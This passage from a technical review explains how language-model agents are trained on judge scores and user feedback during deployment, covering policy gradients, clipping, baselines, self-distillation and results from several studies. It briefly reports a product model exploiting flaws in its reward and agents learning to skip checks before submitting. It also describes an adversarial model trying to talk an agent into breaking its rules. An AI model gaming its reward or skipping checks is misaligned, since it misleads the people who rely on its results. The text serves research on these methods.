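| Li and colleagues | Choose the better of two actions, 984 pairs | 75.1% correct (Claude-4.5-haiku) | 49.4% (Qwen3-4B) |
| Wan and colleagues | Find about 500 bad steps among 5,634 | F1 of 45.7% (DeepSeek and Gemini models together) | F1 of 38.0% (SeekJudge-9B) |
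| *CUARewardBench* | Judge 346 key steps | 81.7% of unanimous approvals correct | |

AgentProcessBench covers 1,000 rollouts in which agents use tools to search the web, answer questions or deal with customers. Two people labelled each step independently and agreed 89.1% of the time, so even a perfect judge would probably disagree with some of the labels. The judges were worse at finding the step where a rollout first went wrong. The best one found it in 65.8% of rollouts, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the judge in OpenClaw-RL's personal-agent experiment, found it in 44.4%.

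That small judge labelled 60.0% of the steps correctly. It would have scored slightly higher by approving every step, since the benchmark's own statistics imply that roughly 63% deserve +1. The result doesn't carry over directly to OpenClaw-RL, where the judge has the easier task of deciding whether one reply sounds satisfied. Wang and colleagues give no accuracy figure for that task. Still, the benchmark is a reason not to expect much from a small judge when the next state is harder to interpret than a complaint.

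On ToolPRMBench, the PRM that Li and colleagues trained with rewards scored 78.6%, above every general-purpose model they tested. Part of its lead comes from two sections of the benchmark that also supplied its training data. In one of those sections, GPT-5 scored 44.1% and Claude-4.5-haiku 45.9%, both worse than guessing. These two models were among the three that checked the benchmark's labels, so their low scores make that section hard to trust. Overall, the benchmark does seem to measure something useful. When Li and colleagues used the models to choose among eight candidates, models with higher benchmark scores helped the agent more, and models that scored below 50% often made it worse.

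Wan and colleagues report F1 on their test, CUAStepBench. F1 is high only if the judge finds most of the bad steps and raises few false alarms. SeekJudge-9B found 33.1% of the bad steps, and 44.5% of the steps it flagged were bad. This means it approved about 96% of good steps and 67% of bad ones, a gap of only 29 percentage points, compared with 100 for a perfect judge. The researchers deliberately kept rollouts whose outcome was hard to determine from the screenshots, so the judge should do better on ordinary work.

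The same judge was still useful for training. Wan and colleagues trained some agents on desktop and browser tasks with SeekJudge's reward and others with the tasks' own hand-written checks. On new tasks, the agents trained with SeekJudge had an average success rate 3.3 percentage points higher (standard error 1.15 points). SeekJudge is much better at scoring whole rollouts, and most of the reward's value may have come from that score. The hand-written checks are also sometimes wrong. In about 1,000 rollouts, a judge built on a larger model disagreed with the checks 71 times. People who reviewed those cases without knowing which verdict came from the judge sided with it more often.

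Judges also have consistent biases. Fan and colleagues found that the best commercial model and the best open model both gave +1 too often, the open model more so. Both had particular trouble with neutral steps, such as a search that turns up nothing, and often marked them as good. A trainer using these labels would reward an agent for taking steps that make no progress.

Language-model judges of chat answers also tend to favour long answers and writing that resembles their own. AgentProcessBench and ToolPRMBench do not isolate either bias, so it is unclear how large these biases are in agent work. OpenClaw-RL would be a natural place to look, because its judge and policy start as the same model. But its published experiment can't reveal a length bias, because the simulated teaching assistant prefers longer comments, and a judge biased towards long answers would still have given the right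 scores.

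## How does one score change the weights?

A score of −1 doesn't identify which of the policy's billions of weights to change, so the trainer uses calculus to compute how a small change in each weight would alter the probability of the edit. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that makes the edit less likely.

### From a score to a direction

Suppose again that the policy edits the file immediately with probability 0.7 and opens it first with probability 0.3. If R(a) is the average score for action a, and π(a) is the probability that the policy takes it, the policy's average score is

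J = Σ π(a) R(a) = 0.7 × R(edit) + 0.3 × R(open).

The trainer wants to raise J. Changing the weights changes only the probabilities, so the slope of J is

∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a),

where ∇ stands for a list of slopes, one for each weight. This sum covers every possible action, including all the ones the policy didn't try. The slope of a logarithm gives a way around this. Since ∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a) divided by π(a), the sum can also take the form

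∇J = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a).

Each action is now weighted by its probability, which is also how often the policy takes it. The trainer can therefore estimate the gradient by multiplying the score of each sampled action by ∇log π(a) and averaging the results. An estimate from one sample is noisy, but it is correct on average if the samples come from the current policy.

Suppose a single weight z controls the choice, with π(edit) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of log π(edit) with respect to z is 1 − π(edit) = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. With a step size of 0.5, a score of −1 changes z by 0.5 × (−1) × 0.3 = −0.15, and the probability of an immediate edit falls from 0.70 to about 0.67. In a real model, an edit consists of many tokens, and its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. The same −1 applies to each token, including the ones that were fine.

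The trainer can subtract a fixed number, called a *baseline*, from every score without changing the average direction of the update. Because the action probabilities sum to 1, the baseline's effect averages to zero. A good baseline makes the estimate less noisy. The score minus the baseline is the *advantage*, A. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual estimator as the average of ∇log π(a|s) × A, where s is everything the policy saw before it acted.

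### The clipped objective

The slope is reliable only near the weights that produced the data. A trainer that takes several steps on one batch can go too far, so most current methods use the clipped objective from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the paper that introduced PPO. For each token, the trainer maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A ),

averaged over the tokens in the batch. The symbols mean the following:

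- ρ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it.
- A is the advantage.
- ε_low and ε_high set how far the ratio may move before the clip takes effect. The 2017 paper used the same number for both. OpenClaw-RL uses 0.2 and 0.28, so its limits are 0.8 and 1.28.
- clip returns ρ if it lies between the two limits, and the nearer limit if it doesn't.
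- min takes the smaller of the two products.

Suppose an action had probability 0.20 when the policy took it and now has probability 0.27. The ratio is 0.27/0.20 = 1.35, which is above the upper limit. The table shows what happens for a positive and a negative advantage, and for an action whose probability has instead fallen to 0.15.

| Probability now | ρ | A | ρA | Clipped product | Smaller one | Next step |
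|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 1.35 | +0.6 | 0.810 | 0.768 | 0.768 | No push |
| 0.27 | 1.35 | −1.4 | −1.890 | −1.792 | −1.890 | Pushes the probability down |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | +0.6 | 0.450 | 0.480 | 0.450 | Pushes the probability up |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | −1.4 | −1.050 | −1.120 | −1.120 | No push |

In the first row, the smaller product is 1.28 × 0.6, which doesn't depend on the current probability, so its slope is zero and this sample stops affecting the weights. In the second row, the probability has risen even though the action was bad, perhaps because other samples in the batch pushed it up. The clip doesn't apply here, so the sample still pushes the probability down. The clip therefore stops a sample from affecting the weights only when the policy has already moved far enough in the direction set by the advantage.

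*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as a low-compute approximation to a strict limit on how far the policy can move. The clip doesn't enforce that limit exactly, because a clipped sample doesn't pull the probability back and other samples may push it further. The clip has no effect on the first step after fresh data arrive, when every ratio is 1. It matters when the trainer takes several steps on one batch or when the data are stale, as they often are with live users.

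### The problem with a single attempt

The trainer still needs a baseline. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the most common method for training reasoning models, has the policy attempt each task several times and uses the mean reward as the baseline. If four attempts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, so the successful attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and the others have −0.25. The original version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

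A live user asks once and gets one answer. The mean of a group of one is the reward itself, so

A = r − r = 0,

whatever the judge's score was. The agent would learn nothing from praise or complaints. Fallah and colleagues excluded GRPO from their experiments for this reason. Mirtaheri and colleagues could use it because their tasks came from benchmarks, so they could run 16 attempts at each task in fresh copies of the environment.

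OpenClaw-RL calls its method for personal agents GRPO, but the method does not compare a group of answers. It sets the advantage equal to the judge's score, which amounts to a baseline of zero. The updates are right on average but noisy when scores are lopsided. If nine in ten scored answers get +1 and the tenth draws a complaint and gets −1, most updates reinforce whatever the policy just did. Subtracting the average score of 0.8 would shrink the advantage of each +1 answer to +0.2 and change that of the −1 answer to −1.8. It would also remove roughly two thirds of the variance in the updates.

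For general agents, Wang and colleagues run eight attempts per task, but adding step scores means they must also choose which steps to compare. They compare all the third steps with one another, all the fourth steps, and so on. This is easy to do, but one attempt may still be searching at step 3 while another is already editing.

Trainers with one attempt per request have three main ways to get a better baseline:

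**A learned value function.** PPO trains a second model, the *critic*, to predict the reward from what the policy has seen so far. Its advantage combines successive prediction errors:

A_t = Σ (γλ)^l δ_(t+l), where δ_t = r_t + γV(t+1) − V(t).

Here, V(t) is the critic's prediction at token t, r_t is any reward at that token, l counts tokens after t, and γ and λ are numbers between 0 and 1 that reduce the influence of later tokens. Fallah and colleagues set both to 1. The intermediate predictions then cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus V(t). A critic can learn that some requests are harder than others, so success on a hard request produces a larger advantage. But it needs extra computation and memory, and in deployment it has to learn from the same few rollouts as the policy.

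**Normalisation over a batch.** *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the mean of the whole batch from each score and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. The batch can contain one answer to each of many requests. The paper recommends this version for real-time sampling and for training with process reward models, where several scores per request are hard to get. With one answer per prompt, it scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark, while GRPO scored 46.8 with four. But the paper's argument assumes large batches, such as 1,024 samples. A mean over OpenClaw-RL's 16 samples would be much noisier, and if all 16 scores were +1, every advantage would be zero.

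**A running baseline.** The trainer keeps an average of past scores and updates it after each new one. For example, the new average could be 95% of the old average plus 5% of the new score. If the average is 0.6 and the next score is −1, the advantage is −1.6 and the average becomes 0.52. This works even with one sample at a time. The trainer can also keep a separate average for each user, so that a user who complains about everything doesn't dominate the updates. The average lags behind when the policy changes quickly, and like a batch mean, it ignores the difficulty of the request.

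The choice changes how strongly one piece of feedback affects the weights:

| Baseline | Advantage after +1 | Advantage after −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of a group of one | 0 | 0 |
| None, as in OpenClaw-RL's personal agent | +1 | −1 |
| Critic that predicts 0.3 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Batch of 12 good and four bad scores, normalised | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Running average of 0.6 | +0.4 | −1.6 |

### Learning from the words of the feedback

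Training on a score of −1 makes an edit less likely, but the score gives no information about what should replace it, while the user's complaint does. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which uses the text of the feedback directly.

The method uses one model in two roles. The *student* sees the request and writes an answer. The *teacher* is the same model, but its prompt also includes the feedback. The teacher doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the student's answer and calculates, at each position, how probable each possible next token would have been if the model had known about the feedback. The advantage of a token is

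A = log( teacher's probability / student's probability ).

Suppose the student assigned probability 0.7 to editing and 0.3 to opening the file. Given the feedback "You should have checked the file first," the teacher assigns them 0.1 and 0.9. Treating each action as one token, the advantage of editing is log(0.1/0.7) = −1.95 and the advantage of opening the file is log(0.9/0.3) = +1.10. The update raises the probability of the better action even though the student never took it. Where the teacher and the student agree, the advantage is about zero and the update barely changes the token's probability.

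In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, a user asks for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, then adds, "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities differ from the student's mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range. A single negative score would have lowered the probability of the whole function.

The loss is the sum over positions of the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token. The trainer treats the teacher's probabilities as constants, because otherwise it could also reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback. To save memory, it tracks the student's 100 most likely tokens at each position and combines the rest. Calculating the teacher's probabilities is much faster than generating another answer.

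Hübotter and colleagues tested where SDPO's benefit comes from by training an eight-billion-parameter model on programming problems. In one version, they averaged SDPO's advantages into one number per answer, which removed the token-level detail but kept the information in the feedback. This version beat GRPO, and full SDPO did better still. So the feedback text helps by itself, and knowing which tokens to change helps further.

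Three of their other results matter for live agents. First, the teacher has to change slowly or not at all. Accuracy reached 49.3% when the teacher's weights moved 1% of the way towards the student's after each step, and 48.8% when they never changed. When the teacher always used the student's latest weights, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Second, SDPO did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, probably because a model that small can't work out from the feedback what it should have written. Third, much of the benefit came from showing the teacher a successful attempt at the same problem. Accuracy after 60 steps was 48.3% when the teacher was given both a successful attempt and the program's output, but 39.9% when it was given only the output. A live agent that fails at its only attempt has no successful one to show the teacher.

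SDPO also has no independent check on whether the feedback is right. If a user complains about a correct edit, the teacher's probabilities may shift towards an incorrect edit, and training will then shift the student's the same way. Hübotter and colleagues note that misleading feedback may prevent learning, but their experiments used program output and correct solutions as feedback rather than users' opinions.

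An agent can learn a bad habit even from accurate feedback. SDPO trains the student to match a teacher that is given the task's outcome and so has less need to look things up. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that this is why agents trained with SDPO on database tasks became less likely to run a test query before submitting an answer. In the last task of one run, 62.5% of attempts ran a query, compared with 100% for both the untrained agent and the one trained with GRPO. GRPO reinforces whole successful attempts, including the queries that made them succeed.

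### OpenClaw-RL's hybrid loss

OpenClaw-RL combines the judge's score with self-distillation. For each token i, the loss is

L_i = w_score × L_i(score) + w_hint × L_i(hint),

with both weights set to 1. L(score) is the negative of the clipped objective, because a trainer minimises a loss. Its advantage is the judge's score. L(hint) is a similar clipped loss whose advantages come from a teacher. The teacher sees the judge's short hint instead of the user's full reply. If there is no usable hint, L(hint) is zero .

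Training can become unstable if the hint makes the teacher's likely tokens very different from the student's. The judge therefore writes up to three hints, and the trainer compares the teacher's four most likely tokens under each hint with the student's four. For example, if the student's top four at one position are *edit*, *open*, *search* and *list*, the hint "Open a file before editing it" might make the teacher's top four *open*, *edit*, *search* and *read*, an overlap of three. A vague hint like "Be more careful" might make the teacher start with an apology, leaving an overlap of only one. The trainer adds up the overlaps over the whole answer and uses the hint with the highest total. In another version, it chooses a hint separately for each token.

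Overlap measures how easily the student can follow a hint, not how useful the hint is. A hint with no effect on the teacher would have perfect overlap, so the method depends on the judge to reject useless hints before the trainer compares them.

To limit the effect of any one token, the trainer then subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's and clips the result to between −C and +C, with C = 1 for personal agents. If the teacher assigns a token 1,000 times the probability that the student does, the clip reduces the difference from 6.9 to 1. In the file example, −1.95 becomes −1 and +1.10 becomes +1. The trainer multiplies these by the student's own probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, which gives advantages of −0.7 for editing and +0.3 for opening the file. The judge's score adds −1 to editing, so the totals are −1.7 and +0.3.

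Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately, using the number of sessions the agent needed to satisfy three simulated users who shared one model.

| Policy | What the trainer used | Average sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Scores and hints, top four tokens | 10.3 |
| 4 billion | Scores and hints, top 20 tokens | 9.8 |
| 4 billion | Scores and hints, top two tokens | 20.2 |
| 4 billion | Scores only | 14.1 |
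| 4 billion | Hints only | 29.7 |
| 32 billion | Scores and hints, best overlap over the answer | 12.5 |
| 32 billion | Scores and a random hint | 16.1 |
| 32 billion | Scores only | 15.8 |

Hints help only when the trainer handles them well. The agent learned no faster with a random hint than with scores alone, and it learned more slowly with only two tokens per position. It learned slowest from hints alone, probably because only corrections produce hints, so it got no reinforcement when a user was satisfied. Choosing a hint for each token instead of each answer made almost no difference (12.4 sessions). These averages have no error ranges, so the small differences could be due to chance.

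In a separate experiment, an agent learned to use tools on mathematics problems with and without the clip on log-probability differences. Without the clip, its responses grew steadily longer, and by the end half of them hit the length limit and were incomplete. With the clip, one in five still did. Wang and colleagues explain that self-distillation pushed the responses to be longer, and the outcome reward did not penalise overlong ones. Self-distillation doesn't always lengthen responses, though. Across Hübotter and colleagues' science and tool-use tasks, SDPO's responses were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's.

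### How often can a trainer reuse a rollout?

Training on each live rollout many times makes more use of scarce data, but the rollout becomes more stale with each update. Fallah and colleagues tested this trade-off in CLaaS by varying the maximum *replay age*, the number of updates after which a rollout leaves the buffer. They measured how often the trained agent resisted attempts to make it break its rules. The untrained agent resisted these attempts 27.2% of the time.

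| Maximum replay age, in updates | REINFORCE++ | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2% | 45.3% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 52.1% |
| 25 | 43.9% | 68.4% |
| 50 | Training collapsed | 75.2% |

Reuse clearly helped up to 25 updates. At 50, REINFORCE++ became unstable, which Fallah and colleagues attribute to the growing gap between the current policy and the one that produced the rollouts. The ratio ρ is meant to correct for this gap, but becomes less reliable as the gap widens. For REINFORCE++, CLaaS also multiplies the ratios of all the tokens in an answer to estimate how much more likely the whole answer has become. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the product is about 2.7. CLaaS caps the product at 2, so the correction is no longer exact.

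SDPO tolerated at least twice the replay age, even with twice the learning rate. Fallah and colleagues credit its slowly changing teacher. It may also help that SDPO's training signal weakens as the student gets closer to the teacher, whereas a stored reward keeps the same sign and size until the clip takes effect. Hübotter and colleagues had tested SDPO only with a single update per batch of fresh data, so the CLaaS result is new evidence that it can also learn from older rollouts.

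The limit of 25 is unlikely to apply to every system. Fallah and colleagues found that replay age and learning rate affected the results more than any other setting they tried, and a lower learning rate should let rollouts stay useful for longer. The REINFORCE++ result at 25 was also noisy (43.9 ± 8.5 over nine trials). Replay age counts updates rather than hours. CLaaS makes 25 updates in about two to four minutes, but on a system that updates a few times a day, a rollout several days old could still have a replay age below 25.

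### What a KL penalty adds

The clip compares the current policy with the one that generated the rollout. Once newer rollouts arrive, that comparison point moves too. A KL penalty adds a fixed comparison point, usually a copy of the model from before training:

total loss = clipped loss + β × KL(current policy, reference policy).

The penalty, scaled by the coefficient β, grows as the policy moves away from the reference. It therefore keeps pulling the policy back, whereas the clip only stops individual samples from pushing it further. This difference matters most when small changes accumulate over many updates.

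A trainer can also subtract the penalty from the reward, as Hu and colleagues do when there is one answer per prompt. For each token, the trainer takes the logarithm of the ratio of the generating policy's probability to the reference's, then adds these up and multiplies the total by β. If the logarithm averages 0.02 over a 500-token answer, the total is 10, and with β = 0.01 the trainer subtracts 0.1. If it averages 0.2, the trainer subtracts 1, which cancels a reward of +1 from the judge. So even a small β can outweigh the judge's reward once the policy has moved far enough from the reference.

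When the penalty is a separate term in the loss, the slope of its estimate matters as well as the value. Averaging the log-ratio gives the right value but a useless slope, because the pushes cancel on average, as they do for a baseline. Hu and colleagues recommend half the square of the log-ratio, which has the correct slope. They criticise the formula common in GRPO because it can produce enormous updates when the current policy gives almost no probability to a token that is plausible under the reference model. OpenClaw-RL uses the GRPO formula for general agents, with β = 0.01.

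It is unclear how much these penalties help in deployment. Fallah and colleagues also used a penalty coefficient of 0.01 for REINFORCE++ and PPO, and found that halving it made little difference. Mirtaheri and colleagues used no KL penalty with GRPO. A strong penalty protects the model's existing behaviour, but it also limits changes that users want, because it penalises any movement away from the reference, whether the model is learning to write longer grading comments or picking up a bad habit. An operator can allow for what the model has learned by replacing the reference with a more recent checkpoint, but any bad habits in that checkpoint become part of the new reference.

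## How much does updating weights in deployment help?

The reported gains range from a few per cent in a commercial product to nearly three times the success rate on an adversarial test. The large gains come from simulations and benchmarks, and the small ones from real users. The studies also used different sources of reward.

| Study | Reward used in training | Model | Source of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
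| Wang and colleagues, OpenClaw-RL | Judge | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | Three simulated users |
| Xia and colleagues, MetaClaw | Process reward model | Kimi-K2.5 | 44 simulated workdays |
| Fallah and colleagues, CLaaS | Checking program | Qwen3-8B | 100 scenarios with a model as the attacker |
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | Benchmark graders | Qwen3.5-9B | 109 benchmark tasks |
| Jain, Tab | User behaviour | Cursor's own model | Real users |
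| Jackson and colleagues, Composer | User behaviour | Cursor's own model | Real users |

### Simulated users and a judge

OpenClaw-RL's main experiment tests whether an agent can learn a person's preferences from ordinary replies. Wang and colleagues had a larger language model, Qwen3-32B, play a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. The tasks came from a set of school mathematics problems. The student sent back any answer that contained bold text, numbered lists or a boxed result. The teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" The first message of a session never mentioned these preferences, so the agent's first answer could reflect them only if the agent had learned from earlier sessions.

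The researchers compared weight updates with Mem0 and Cognee, two systems that store notes from past conversations without changing the weights. The table shows how many sessions the agent needed to learn each user's preferences, so lower numbers are better.

| Simulated user | Weight updates, one shared model | Mem0, shared | Weight updates, separate models | Mem0, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
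| Student | 11.6 | 13.6 | 19.2 | 13.4 |
| Teaching assistant | 8.2 | 15.8 | 11.8 | 16.0 |
| Teacher | 11.4 | 14.2 | 14.0 | 15.8 |
| Average | 10.3 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 15.1 |

With a shared model, weight updates needed 29% fewer sessions than Mem0. With separate models, the two methods' averages were almost equal, but results varied widely between users. Weight updates needed about four fewer sessions for the teaching assistant and nearly six more for the student. The student's preference may be harder to train because the agent has to drop several formatting habits at once, while the teaching assistant mainly wants longer comments. Cognee's averages were close to Mem0's, at 14.9 and 15.1.

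Once the student has complained about bold text, a one-line note saying "no bold text" should be enough for the next session. The memory systems took 13 or 14 sessions, which suggests that Mem0 stored or retrieved the wrong notes, or that the four-billion-parameter model often ignored them. The experiment therefore shows that weight updates can match or beat these two products with this small model, but a better system of notes might have beaten both. The experiment also has no result for an agent that doesn't adapt.

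OpenClaw-RL improved results on mathematics and desktop tasks by adding a judge's step scores to an outcome reward, but these experiments involved no user and don't measure how much updating weights in deployment helps. The mathematics test has 30 problems, so the rise from 0.19 to 0.25 is about two more correct answers.

MetaClaw provides the larger test of rewards from a process reward model. Xia and colleagues wrote 934 questions set over 44 simulated workdays. Some were multiple-choice questions about workplace rules. Others asked the agent to create or edit files, and an automatic checker passed a file only if it met every condition. After each question, the agent learned how it had done. Kimi-K2.5 did the work under three conditions:

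| Condition | Accuracy, 30-day part | Files fully correct, 30-day part | Accuracy, 14-day part | Files fully correct, 14-day part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Written instructions | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Written instructions and weight updates | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

Weight updates added 12.3 and 12.7 percentage points to accuracy, about twice as much as the written instructions had. In one task from day 18, for example, the agent had to append a record with four fields to a deployment log. Without adaptation, it gave the time field the wrong name and left out the list of changes. With the written instructions, it learned the required time format but still omitted the list. After the weight updates, it filled in all four fields and made a backup of the file.

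The agent also improved over time. In the 14-day part, where the same formatting rules kept coming up, it passed about 9% of the daily file checks at first and all of them on days 12 and 14. In the 30-day part, its final accuracy was almost the same as that of GPT-5.2 without adaptation (41.1%). Written instructions raised GPT-5.2's accuracy only to 44.0%, and Xia and colleagues did not update its weights.

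These are the best results here for weight updates with model-generated step scores, but they come from one model and have no error ranges. Xia and colleagues also didn't test weight updates alone, so they can say that the updates helped an agent that already had written instructions, but not whether the updates or the instructions would help more on their own. Training also slightly lowered multiple-choice accuracy as the agent got better at working with files.

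### Real users without a judge

Cursor's results come from people doing their own work. Jain reports that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and that users accepted suggestions at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, still accept about 25, and reject about 54 instead of 75.

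For Composer, Jackson and colleagues ran an A/B test, giving some users the old version and others the new one. With the new version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer follow-ups expressing dissatisfaction, and responses took 10.3% less time. If these are relative changes and 100 in every 1,000 follow-ups had expressed dissatisfaction, the new figure would be about 97, which is still a lot fewer complaints at Cursor's scale.

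Both posts give only headline figures, without sample sizes or error ranges, and Jain doesn't describe how Cursor compared the two Tab models. The figures also measure something close to what the models were rewarded for. Tab's reward depends directly on whether users accept a suggestion, so a higher acceptance rate mainly shows that the training worked. Composer's reward comes from users' responses and edits, and Cursor has found the model exploiting flaws in it. A measure that isn't part of the reward, such as how many bugs users find a month later, would be stronger evidence of better code.

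None of the studies in the table combines real users with rewards from a judge. Several claims about judge-based systems therefore rest on simulations:

- An agent can learn one person's preferences from ordinary replies in 10 to 15 sessions.
- It learns faster when several people share one model.
- Corrections that a judge extracts from replies speed up learning beyond what scores alone achieve.
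- Updates based on a process reward model help an office agent finish more of its tasks.

The first two seem most likely to weaken with real people, who are less consistent than the simulated users. A real student might also fix the formatting herself and say nothing, so the judge would have no complaint to score.

### Weight updates or examples in the prompt?

CLaaS and the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues both compare weight updates with in-context adaptation, using small Qwen models and automatic checks. They reach opposite conclusions about which works better.

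Fallah and colleagues gave their agent a system prompt containing several complicated rules. Over several turns, another language model tried to talk the agent into breaking them, and it changed its approach as the agent improved. This attacker reduced the untrained agent's success rate from 54.3% to 27.2%. The researchers divided the 100 scenarios into five groups of 20 and tested the agent after it trained on each group. The in-context version of the agent received examples from other scenarios.

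| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Not reported | 27.2% |
| Examples in the prompt | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 75.2% |

The final score includes scenarios the agent had already trained on, so the score on unseen groups is a better guide to how it would handle new attacks. SDPO's score on those groups is also more than double that of in-context adaptation, and its lead is much larger than the variation between runs. The agent also forgot roughly half as much with SDPO as with in-context adaptation.

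Mirtaheri and colleagues used tasks in environments that an agent can become familiar with: 22 issues from one code repository, 21 tasks in an environment of simulated apps, 22 measurements in a text-based laboratory, and 44 faulty queries to one database. The agent made 16 attempts at each task, and the researchers scored these attempts before the agent could learn from them, so each score measures how much earlier tasks had helped. The agent then learned from its attempts and made another 16, or two more rounds of 16 with SDPO, before the next task.

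For in-context adaptation, they put complete records of past attempts into the prompt, up to about 76,000 tokens. They tried four rules for choosing the records. The best kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding records when the space ran out. The bottom two rows of this table use that rule.

| Method | Code repository | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
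| No adaptation | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| SDPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Past attempts in the prompt | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Past attempts and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Putting past attempts in the prompt improved the score by 20.6 points, while GRPO improved it by 8.2. The researchers picked the best of the four rules after seeing the results, which slightly favours the prompt method, but even the worst rule reached 43.5%. GRPO did about as well as past attempts only on the database, where the agent had twice as many tasks to learn from. SDPO, which clearly did best in CLaaS, made the agent slightly worse overall and much worse with apps.

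Adding GRPO to the best prompt rule gained 2.2 points. This is small given standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, and with apps the combination did worse than the prompt alone. But GRPO raised the mean under all four prompt rules. It helped most, by 6.3 points, when the prompt held a fixed set of early attempts that could include failures. With that rule, GRPO helped in all 20 combinations of environment and task order.

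The two methods seem to teach different things. Agents with past attempts in the prompt spent fewer turns looking up code and documentation, presumably because the records contained what they needed. But on the database, they increasingly submitted queries without running them first. When Mirtaheri and colleagues added GRPO, the agents went back to testing their queries, and they still did fewer lookups in the other environments. In one task about splitting an electricity bill, the agent with only past attempts sent payment requests for the wrong amounts and submitted immediately. The agent with both methods read the requests back before submitting, and the amounts were correct. A record of a quick success can encourage an agent to skip checks, but GRPO makes the agent less likely to take shortcuts that fail.

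The researchers also tested the new weights and the records separately in two of the combined agents. On the code repository, one agent succeeded in 43.8% of attempts with both, 32.1% with the weights alone, and 23.6% with the records alone. The other agent, which worked with apps, kept most of its performance with the records alone but did worse than the untrained model with the weights alone. The agents had already seen the tasks in these tests, so the results may partly reflect memorised answers.

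### Why the rankings differ

The most likely explanation is that the agents had to learn different kinds of things. A successful record from the apps environment shows which function moves a file and what arguments it takes, and the agent can copy this into the next task. The CLaaS agent already had its rules in the prompt but needed to keep following them under pressure, and a record of how it refused one trick is of limited use against a different one. Repeated training can make refusal more likely across many kinds of conversation.

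This would also explain why SDPO did well in CLaaS but badly in the study with a database task. In a database task, a student that imitates a teacher that already knows the outcome can learn to skip queries it needs. In CLaaS, the rules are already in the student's prompt, so it has nothing to look up.

Several differences in method may have widened the gap. Mirtaheri and colleagues made eight GRPO updates per task but only three SDPO updates, or between 63 and 132 in a whole run. At 3 to 12 updates per scenario, CLaaS could make several hundred over 100 scenarios. CLaaS also did better when it reused rollouts for longer, so SDPO may have had too little training in Mirtaheri and colleagues' study.

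The 16 attempts also helped the prompt method, although it doesn't need a group of attempts to calculate an advantage. If each attempt independently succeeds 15% of the time, an agent with one attempt per task gets a successful record for 15% of tasks, while an agent with 16 gets one for about 93% (1 − 0.85¹⁶). A live user provides only one attempt and usually no grader, so an agent in deployment would collect good examples much more slowly. CLaaS more realistically gave its agent one attempt at each scenario, but the agent still had a reliable check of the result.

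Neither study varies these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unclear. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite other comparisons, which are also mixed. In one, optimising the prompt beat reinforcement learning on a fixed set of training data. In another, the prompt limited performance on some types of task and the weights limited it on others.

The results support adding facts and worked examples to the prompt before trying weight updates, since this helped most with repositories and apps and requires no training. Weight updates look more useful for habits, such as following rules under pressure or checking work before submitting it. The MetaClaw example fits this pattern, because the written instructions gave the agent the time format but didn't make it complete every field.

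### Learning without rewards or without new weights

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that updates the weights without a reward. After a batch of games, the model reads the records and writes down general lessons, such as what a symbol on the map seems to mean. Self-distillation then trains the model to behave as if the lessons were still in its prompt. The improved model plays again, and the cycle repeats.

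The tests used two small puzzle games whose rules the model had to discover. In Frozen Lake, a 1.7-billion-parameter model won 7.3% of games at first, 23.8% with the lessons in its prompt, and 31.1% after training on them. The corresponding figures for a 4-billion-parameter model in Sokoban were 7.5%, 18.2%, and 21.4%. Both methods used the same lessons, but training also used at least 1,280 additional game records, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of storing the lessons in the weights instead of the prompt.

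Dong and colleagues also tried complete records instead of lessons. In Sokoban, these raised the win rate to only 10.9% when placed in the prompt and 7.8% when used for training. Complete records worked well for Mirtaheri and colleagues, probably because a grader chose the best of 16 attempts to keep. Without a reward, the model can't easily filter out its failures, and at a 7.5% win rate nearly all of its records are failures. In Frozen Lake, the smaller model did better with its own lessons than with a larger model's.

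*Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* takes the opposite approach and keeps the weights fixed. For each step that the evaluator has scored, its memory holds the situation, the action and the total of later scores. When the agent meets a similar situation, the system retrieves these entries and estimates an advantage for each candidate action. It then adjusts the model's preference for that action:

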